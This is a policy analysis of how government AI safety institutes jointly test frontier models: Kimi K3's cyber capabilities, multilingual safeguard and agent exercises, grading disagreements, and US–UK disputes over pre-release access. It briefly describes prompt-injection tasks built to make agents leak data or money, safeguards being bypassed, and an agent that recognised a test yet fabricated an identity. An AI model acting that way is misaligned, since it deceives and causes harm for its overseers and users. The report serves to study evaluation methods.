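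Kimi K3 is a large language model from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. Moonshot made it available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the files that make up the trained model, by 27 July. Once the weights are public, anyone with the hardware can run and change the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before the weights were due.

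The institutes tested only cyber capabilities, using two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The model must turn a given weakness into a working attack, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

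| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June 2026 | Most capable US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Weaknesses turned into full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while two of the strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

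The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for other models use more tests. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it included a deliberate path for the attacker.

The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with safeguards on. For a criminal choosing between the publicly available versions, the gap would probably be smaller than the one measured.

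Both developers in the 2024 evaluations were American, so CAISI was testing companies from its own country, and UK AISI could have served as a check if loyalty or politics had made CAISI too lenient. Moonshot is Chinese, and agreement was politically easy because neither institute was reviewing a domestic developer or had to question the other's judgement of one. CAISI had already evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by itself. Any temptation would have been to overstate how far a Chinese model lagged behind, and two allied governments are not well placed to catch each other doing that. An institute from a country with no leading developer of its own would have been a more useful second evaluator.

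The Kimi K3 assessment also shows less about how the two institutes worked together than the 2024 reports, which attribute each test to one institute. The 2026 assessment credits "UK AISI / CAISI" throughout, so outsiders cannot tell whether both institutes ran each test or they divided the tests between them. The institutes updated the assessment on 12 August without explaining what they had changed, and they did not mention sending Moonshot their findings. Moonshot released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. The institutes had not publicly asked it to withhold them.

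### Added coverage and review

In a joint evaluation, two institutes can cover more by running different tests, but this doesn't check whether either one missed something in its own tests. For that, one institute has to review the other's work by repeating its tests or at least examining its evidence.

The published joint evaluations mostly added coverage. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and described the work on Claude as parallel testing. The added coverage was useful. CAISI relied on public benchmarks, which other researchers can repeat, while many of UK AISI's challenges were private and so less likely to be in a model's training data, so a weakness in one approach was less likely to affect both. CAISI also ran its cyber and software tests on Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, which should make it fairly easy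 for either institute to run the other's tasks.

Neither of the 2024 reports records one institute examining the other's raw data, or any repeated test apart from the shared jailbreak. Neither records a disagreement, even where the cyber results for o1 diverged. People from two other American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, read CAISI's records of o1's attempts at Cybench. British staff may have seen the same records, and the two teams may have argued at length in private, but no published record shows this.

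Small errors in the reports suggest that any cross-reading was light:

- Both reports state that 13 of UK AISI's operating-system challenges overlap with its "12 Network Operations tasks", which is impossible. The sentence passed from the November report into the December one.
- UK AISI's summary gives o1 a score of 46% on the apprentice-level challenges, but the detailed section gives 36%. There were 13 of these challenges, and no whole number of them comes to 36%, so the summary is probably right.
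- CAISI describes nine MLAgentBench tasks in the o1 report, but its table of results lists eight, and o1's average score is the average of those eight.

None of these errors changes a conclusion, and tired staff commonly make such mistakes at the end of a short project. But if either institute had checked the other's numbers against the data, it would probably have caught at least one.

On the five questions for substantive review, the institutes did best on skill. Both could run demanding tests on new models, which few other governments could do in 2024. They also gave the developers their findings before release, when changes were still possible. The agreement provided for shared access to models, so each institute could have had the evidence it needed to check the other. But neither had a duty to answer the other's objections, and the developers had no published duty to answer either institute.

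It is also hard to show that the joint tests led a developer to change anything. The joint reports record no fix, delay or new safeguard that followed from the findings. Anthropic released Claude after both institutes had got past its safeguards with known attacks. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing as part of the company's work with outside experts. OpenAI noted the institutes' tests in its safety report on o1 but said they were "not included in this report". The companies may have made changes that they did not announce. OpenAI later said that its voluntary work with CAISI and UK AISI had led to "real-world security improvements", and gave joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse as one example. This is good evidence that institutes can get a developer to act, but it does not show that either institute had first improved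 the other's findings.

A modest review would not take much more time. Each institute could give the other the complete records for a random tenth of its tasks to rescore without seeing the original scores. Where the institutes' results conflicted, as they did for o1, each could run a few of the other's tasks. The final report could then state how often the scorers agreed and list any remaining disagreements. UK AISI might hesitate to share its private challenges, because they lose their value if they leak into training data, and CAISI could not share classified work freely. But neither objection applies to Cybench or ExploitBench, which are public.

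Kimi K3 would be a good model to start with. Its weights are public, so access doesn't end on a release date, and any institute with enough computing power can repeat the ExploitBench runs. In July, UK AISI planned to test the model on its own cyber tasks once the weights were released. As of late October, its list of posts included no results from that test.

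## The Network's joint testing exercises

The Network has published three exercises in which several members tested the same models. They were timed for its meetings in San Francisco in November 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Vancouver in July 2025. The members mainly wanted to compare and improve their methods, and cared less about the results for any particular model. The exercises are therefore the best public evidence on whether institutes that run the same test get the same result.

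| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead institutes | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in each half of the exercise |
| Subjects | School maths, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages; cyberattacks | Data leakage and fraud in nine languages; cyberattacks |
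| Size | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 safeguard prompts per language | 156 leakage and fraud tasks per language; 119 cyber tasks |
| US role | Joint lead | Comments on the cyber analysis | None recorded |

### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their account, published by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, credits the other members only with "input". The three teams met weekly and recorded the settings they chose. They used two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese AI developer of the same name), partly to see how well the platforms could work together.

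The members picked three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to check whether the model invents an answer. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages, and only the American institute ran it. The members knew that the first two were probably too easy to separate the best models, but they only wanted to see whether three teams would get the same score.

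The three teams' scores on GSM8K differed at first. Singapore scored the model at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%, although all three teams had shown it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore teams had even used the same eight examples. The teams then exchanged code and output logs, read through the model's answers together, and traced the difference to two settings: the limit on how many tokens (word fragments) the model could write, and the rule the software used to pick the final answer out of the text. A limit that is too low can cut the model off before it reaches its answer, and a poor rule can miss an answer that is there. After the teams debugged the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

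A score of 89.9% is believable for a good model, so a team working alone would have had little reason to doubt it. The Singaporean team realised something was wrong because two other teams had measured higher scores. They were able to find the cause because all three teams were willing to share their logs.

On MMMLU, Llama did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. Some of this gap may come from the test, because the American team had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for all 14 languages. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, and applied this in the second exercise.

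### Three scores on one reading test

On SQuAD 2.0, the three institutes again got different scores, but this time no team had made a mistake.

The benchmark uses the F1 score, which compares the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the model gave. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

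F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a passage describes a bridge, the question is when it opened, and the reference answer is "May 1937". A model that answers "May 1937" gets 100%. If it answers "It opened in May 1937", only two of its five words match, so its precision is 40%. Its recall is still 100%, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.4 × 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 57%, even though it understood the passage equally well both times. On a question that the passage doesn't answer, the model gets 100% for declining to answer and 0% for anything else. The overall score is the average across all questions.

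A model's score on SQuAD 2.0 therefore depends partly on whether it has information about the kind of answer expected, and the three institutes provided different amounts of guidance on this.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

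Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap. A benchmark is a sample of the questions one could ask, and the standard error measures how much the score would typically vary between samples of the same size. The institutes did not define their margins, but the figures match one standard error for a test of this size. SQuAD 2.0's usual test set has 11,873 questions, and a score around 73% on that many questions has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

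The British and American scores are 9.4 points apart. The standard error of the difference is √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5 points, so the gap is about 19 times the typical chance difference. Statisticians usually take a difference seriously at about two standard errors. Singapore gave no margin, but if its standard error was also 0.4, its score is about ten standard errors from the American one and seven from the British one. Chance probably explains even less of these gaps than that, because all three teams likely used the same questions, and an unusually easy or hard set would have moved all their scores in the same direction.

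The remaining explanation for the different scores is the set-up. The recorded difference between the British and Singaporean runs is the four worked examples, and their scores differ by 4.2 points. The Americans gave no examples, but they asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving their prompts for this test. Since they made these changes together, nobody can tell from the three scores how much each one added.

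The evidence that prompting caused the gap is strong but incomplete. The teams had varied their prompts to see the effect, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes attributed the gap to those choices. But differences in software can also lower a model's score by several points, as the GSM8K results had just shown. Each institute could have tested the explanation directly by running the other two's prompts on its own system. If each set of prompts had produced similar scores at every institute, prompting would have been the cause. The members did examine how scores varied with prompting strategy, but the published account contains only the three scores.

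### What a foreign score is worth

Suppose a government required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge. With a gap like the one on SQuAD 2.0, the American institute would score the model above 80, and the British and Singaporean institutes would score it below. Each could correctly report a margin of error of less than half a point, because the margin accounts for chance in the selection of questions but not for the choice of prompt, which mattered far more here.

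The British score is closer to what someone would get by asking the model without much preparation, while the American score is closer to what the model can do when someone works at it. The American score usually matters more in a test of dangerous abilities, because an attacker will also work at it. An institute that accepted the lower score without asking how the test was set up could conclude that a model was safer than it is.

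An institute should therefore accept another institute's score only together with the prompts, settings and scoring rule. It should also avoid comparing two models' scores when different institutes produced them, because a nine-point gap might come entirely from differences in set-up. In its later guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators always to score answers the same way but lets them vary prompts to suit the purpose of the test.

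A partial check would also take little work. With 400 questions drawn at random from SQuAD 2.0, an institute would get a standard error of about two points, which is too large for ranking similar models but small enough to detect a nine-point gap between a foreign institute's score and its own.

### Ten languages, two kinds of grader

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards hold when the user does not write in English. Singapore led this part with Japan. The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They published a summary in time for the Paris meeting and a longer report later. The current version of the longer report is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026).

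Singapore's team took 699 prompts from three existing sets. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and some were deliberately harmless. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in total, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore then ran the tests in all ten languages. Another language model graded each answer as acceptable or not, as did staff who knew the language. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

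On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report names the two models but does not match them to these scores. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, staying within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, however, English answers scored below those in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

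The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was between 6% and 9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or below in the other four languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The automated grader passed the answer as factual and cautious, while the human grader failed it for helping.

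The members' first summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), linked such disagreements especially to languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures only partly fit that explanation, because Japanese had the most disagreement and Kiswahili was among the languages with the least. Differences in how strictly the institutes graded could also have affected the figures. Each institute graded its own languages, mostly with only a few people and little cross-checking, so a high figure for Japanese could mean that the automated grader was bad at Japanese or that the Japanese staff were strict. Several institutes would have had to grade the same answers to distinguish between the two.

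The Canadian institute found a problem with a prompt that tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadians were grading the Cantonese answers from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016, so helping was legal. A team in one country could easily have missed this. The institute recommended that future exercises account for such differences when choosing prompts.

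The UK led the other half of the exercise, in which the members tested Mistral Large on Cybench and on a private French benchmark. UK AISI ran both, with 800 attempts on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks to see whether the language changed the model's abilities. The summary gives no success rates, but it reports that the members had agreed on their prompts before they began, and that this saved them much of the time they had spent reconciling results in the pilot.

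That saving made faults harder to detect. The GSM8K fault was found because three teams had built their tests separately. When one institute runs nearly everything and the others grade its output, a fault in its software affects every language, and there are no independent results to compare against. Japan and Australia did rerun the tests in Japanese and Mandarin, but they used the same settings and varied only the computing environment slightly. Institutes would keep the pilot's advantage of separate testing if they each ran a small sample on their own before agreeing on common settings.

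### Agents, fraud and hacking

The third exercise tested AI agents and was the largest the members had run, according to UK AISI's July 2025 summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The full report is *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026). Both omit the models' names.

Singapore led the half of the exercise on data leakage and fraud. Two models, one open and one closed, each received 156 tasks in nine languages, along with simulated tools such as a file reader or an email account. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others combined a harmless request with a prompt injection meant to make the agent send out private data or money. A third group carried accidental risks, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

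The better model passed 46% of its tasks on average and the other 23%. Even the best language in this exercise scored below the weakest category in the second. Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises used different models and tasks, but they think the drop may be a sign that models are harder to keep safe when they act than when they only talk.

A pass rate of 23% does not mean that the agent did harm in the other 77% of cases, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, or if it tried one of the accidentally risky tasks and couldn't manage the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such execution failures.

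The sample was also small, with 156 tasks and one run per model in each language. At that size, a pass rate near 40% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points either way, so most differences of a few points between languages could be due to chance. Some agents also detected that the situation was not real. One created a false identity for an official application and added that such simulations should be used responsibly.

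The two models used as automated graders in this exercise disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The automated graders were usually more lenient. In one task, they classified a request to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one as harmless. Disagreement was much higher than in the second exercise, probably mainly because the tasks were harder. But Singapore had also moved the automated grades off the main grading sheet, after feedback that they might influence the human graders. If they had influenced the human graders in the second exercise, the disagreement rates recorded there were too low.

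The other institutes questioned the method more than they had before. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English answers. France noticed that Singapore had instructed the automated grader to work out whether each task was malicious, although the testers already knew. France wrote a simpler version of the instructions, added a question about tool failures and tried it out on a model of its own. South Korea reran the test five times at each of eleven temperatures (a setting for how random a model's output is) and found no significant effect on safety.

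The UK led the half of the exercise on cyberattacks. With the EU AI Office and Australia, it ran two open models on two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks), giving each model ten attempts per task. The three institutes then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most, and most of the other changes made little difference. Removing a tool or adding instructions to reason step by step had no significant effect, and the models solved almost no additional tasks when the institutes doubled the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million.

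This is consistent with the pilot, in which prompting may have moved a score by nine points, because the cyber team made fairly small changes and Cybench was very hard for both models with any prompt. But it does mean that an institute can't know in advance which settings matter. A higher temperature worsened one model's performance and didn't affect the other's, possibly because the second model had other settings that limited its randomness. The full report identifies the affected model as Model E, but UK AISI's summary identifies it as Model F.

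Across the ten attempts, one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks only some of the time, and the second did so on 39. A single run would therefore have recorded success or failure partly by luck on about half the tasks. The scores became more stable up to about five attempts, after which more runs added little. The data leakage and fraud tests, the other half of the exercise, used one attempt per task, which weakens their results.

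The testers also found faults in the simulated computers, such as missing files, in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed. These tasks were still solvable in other ways, but UK AISI acknowledged that the faults may have made the models look weaker than they were.

### Who ran the models, and where the Americans went

Taking part in an exercise could mean anything from designing it to translating prompts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what each of the ten members did, based on the published reports. The lead institutes always ran models. Australia also ran models in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the third. The reports record no model runs by Canada or Kenya.

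Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. Its staff first graded answers in Kiswahili, and then wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues point out that the automated graders did worst in languages whose speakers had little control over the test. For example, no Indian institute took part, although Hindi and Telugu were among the languages tested. They do not claim that the lack of control caused the poor grading, and they note that Canada, a rich country, was in much the same position as Kenya. Either country may have chosen its role, and the reports may omit some of their work.

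The division of labour limited what the smaller institutes could check. A Kenyan grader could read an answer in Kiswahili and overrule the machine's grade. If Singapore's software had cut the answer short, as it may have done on GSM8K in the pilot, the grader could have suspected the fault but could not have rerun the test to confirm it.

The United States withdrew from the joint exercises in stages. It helped lead the pilot and ran all three benchmarks. In the second exercise, it contributed "input and analysis" on the cyber tests, according to the Network's summary. Neither the full report on the language tests nor the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists it as a participant. It had no recorded role in the third exercise, although the cyber team used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written. None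 of these accounts gives a reason. The Trump administration took office between the first and second exercises, so a change of policy is an obvious possibility. But the United States remained a member of the Network, and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 with the British.

No fourth exercise has followed. Adan and colleagues found none by October 2026, 15 months after the third, although the first three had appeared within eight months. Japan AISI's *活動(International)* page, which lists activities up to May 2026, shows none after the third either. At their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the members planned more written guidance, particularly on agents, but UK AISI's account of the meeting mentions no new joint test. The closest successor is a test by only two members, Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart. They gave agents 12 office and customer-service tasks and found that the agents could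 complete a task correctly and still mishandle data.

### Checking a method without checking a decision

The GSM8K correction is the clearest published case of one institute changing its result because colleagues had examined it. The colleagues saw the code and logs and knew enough to find the fault, and correcting it changed the score by 6.3 points. This kind of error is dangerous in a safety test because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

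But the correction affected no decision. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B months earlier, and anyone could download it regardless of what the three institutes found. The same was true of Mistral Large and Gemma 2. In the second exercise, the members stated that their results did not indicate whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release". In the third, they did not name the models, so a regulator who read that an agent had passed 23% of its tasks could not find out whose it was. Anonymity probably made it easier for nine governments to publish together without a dispute with a developer. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim as improving testing methods, not ranking models.

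In the joint exercises, the members worked on a shared test from the start, and no institute presented its own conclusions for the others to review. They disagreed about how to translate a tool or when an answer counted as harmful. In a review, UK AISI might have concluded that a certain model gave attackers little help, and the Japanese or French institute could have argued that UK AISI had not tried hard enough. The joint work makes a later review easier, because the reviewers will know which settings to ask about.

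Time would be the main difficulty in using the pilot's method on an unreleased model. The three teams had weeks in October and November 2024 to compare results, exchange logs and repeat runs, and they could return to the model whenever they liked. Before a release, the developer controls how long such work can take and whether a second institute can join.

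## Access to unreleased models and the order of testing

A foreign institute needs two consents before it can test an unreleased model. The developer has to provide access, and the developer's home government has to allow it, because the government can forbid the company to share the model abroad or pressure it not to. CAISI needs only the developer's consent for American models. UK AISI needs both consents for almost every leading model, since Britain is not home to any major AI developer, and most of the Network's members are in the same position. In 2026, the US government blocked foreign access to American models once by legal order and, according to unnamed officials, a second time by a request to developers.

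### How each institute gets access

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers and that changing this would take new legislation. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that some developers had not let the institute test their models, despite their agreement at the Bletchley Park summit, and called on the next government to identify those developers.

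Ministers have since been reluctant to discuss early access to models. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access to their models as Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether UK AISI had access to a model if the institute publishes nothing about it.

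CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It later renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described the older partnerships as "ongoing". The commerce secretary has also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. NIST's announcement says the agreements support information-sharing, but it does not mention foreign institutes. The American and British governments had agreed in their 2024 memorandum to share access to models, but a dispute still followed.

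### An executive order and an export ban

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order required officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

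The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft, which Trump did not sign, allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order does not mention foreign institutes. UK AISI might qualify as a trusted partner, but the stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Even then, it would start testing only after the American review had ended. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role, so the first American reviewer could be an intelligence agency that cannot show its findings to most foreign colleagues.

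About ten days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals worldwide, including its own non-American staff. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lutnick reportedly imposed the controls because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, according to *What does global governance of AI look like?*, a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, and it restored most access the next day.

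A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. A peer complained in the same debate that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes' notice of the ban. A foreign institute in the middle of a test would have had no more warning than that. Security specialists also objected that the ban put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

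In November, the Commerce Department formally repealed a different, Biden-era control on model weights. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) notes that the government had never enforced it. The repeal probably makes little difference to foreign testers, because Lutnick apparently had not needed that rule in June.

### A voluntary review that companies found hard to refuse

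On 25 June, while the export controls were still in force, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. The report relied on one unnamed source. OpenAI executives said at a briefing soon afterwards that the voluntary framework in the June order did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

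Officials met technology companies on 4 August to settle the review process, which was to cover only closed models, whose developers keep control of the weights. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the government would ever publish the details. Later that month, CNBC cited two unnamed people who said that the government was now deciding who got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported this claim and the White House's reply that participation was voluntary. An official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful* said that decisions on release "rest entirely with the companies".

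Both accounts could be accurate, because a company that had seen Anthropic switch off two products at short notice would have good reason to agree to a request it could legally refuse.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that UK AISI had not tested the model, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which began on 3 September.

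On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) and other outlets repeated the story. An unnamed British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose article ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government said it was working closely with Washington and the companies, but neither confirmed nor denied the request.

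The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded when Rozen covered the story that day. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan confirmed on 12 October that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had worked with Washington "to retain access", wording that avoids conceding that Britain had lost it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

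| Claim | Confirmed on the record | Based on unnamed sources or press reports |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | Yes, by de Zoete | |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Yes, by de Zoete | |
| The White House asked for US testing first | No | US and British officials |
| That request kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI | No | Press reports |
| The White House withdrew the request | Only indirectly, by Narayan | The Telegraph |
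| UK AISI is testing new American models | Yes, by Narayan | |

The link between the request and Mythos 5.1 is the least well-supported part of the story. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presented the request as the cause, but according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, Anthropic said only that the model was available "to a set of U.S. organizations". If CNBC's sources were right about the partner lists, American officials might have excluded foreign testers by not approving them. Anthropic could also have decided to exclude them itself.

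An American official claimed in Politico that US review first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that claim, because the Americans may have tested the model first and then allowed UK AISI to test it. If so, the policy delayed UK AISI's access to Astra, while UK AISI had no access at all to another model.

British access to at least one company's unreleased models has since resumed, or never stopped. On 1 December, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The target was a realistic company network with no deliberately built route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in after five hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing, though UK AISI had expected the test to last for months. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release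 version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model had been on sale for two weeks when the findings came out. OpenAI had released it with tighter restrictions on dangerous cyber help, but did not link them to the British tests in its reported statement.

Neither Narayan's announcement nor the December results name a new Anthropic model, so neither shows whether UK AISI has regained early access to the company's strongest systems.

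### The case for American first sight

The senior US official explained the request to Politico by saying that the companies are American and that the government wants to secure US systems before partners get the models.

The second reason is the stronger one. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is useful to attackers until someone fixes them, and testers often get the model with its safeguards removed. Each additional organisation with access, including a friendly government's institute, is another place from which someone could steal the model or leak what it can do. The home government also has the power to act against the developer, and it will get much of the blame if the model does serious damage. Models have become far better at cyberattacks since the 2024 evaluations, so early sharing is now riskier for the US government.

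But this is an argument for a temporary head start. Once American agencies have had time to test the model and protect their own systems, they need another reason to keep an ally waiting. The companies' nationality might be one if the aim is to control who benefits from American technology, but that aim has little to do with safety.

The British government answered that the risks "do not stop at national borders". American companies sell their models in Britain, and criminals can use them against British targets from anywhere. In November, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, cut millions of people off from its online services for days. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the government was treating it as AI-enabled, although investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards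 as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Early access also gives a country time to prepare. Alongside UK AISI's December findings, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to disconnect any system that did not need the internet and warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

Without the model, Britain could not check a warning from CAISI. An American official could still argue that warnings are enough, because British defenders could act on what CAISI tells them. That argument would be more convincing if CAISI had published more of its recent work and could share its classified findings freely.

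### Three possible orders

If the home institute tests first, the foreign institute gets whatever time is left before release. In parallel testing, both start together. If only the home institute tests before release, the foreign institute has to wait until the model is released.

| Order | Second institute's time before release | Second institute's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Home first | Whatever the home institute leaves, possibly none | The model, and the first findings if the home institute may share them |
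| Parallel | The same as the home institute's | The model, but no finished findings to check |
| Home only | None | Published or shared findings; later, the public version if there is one |

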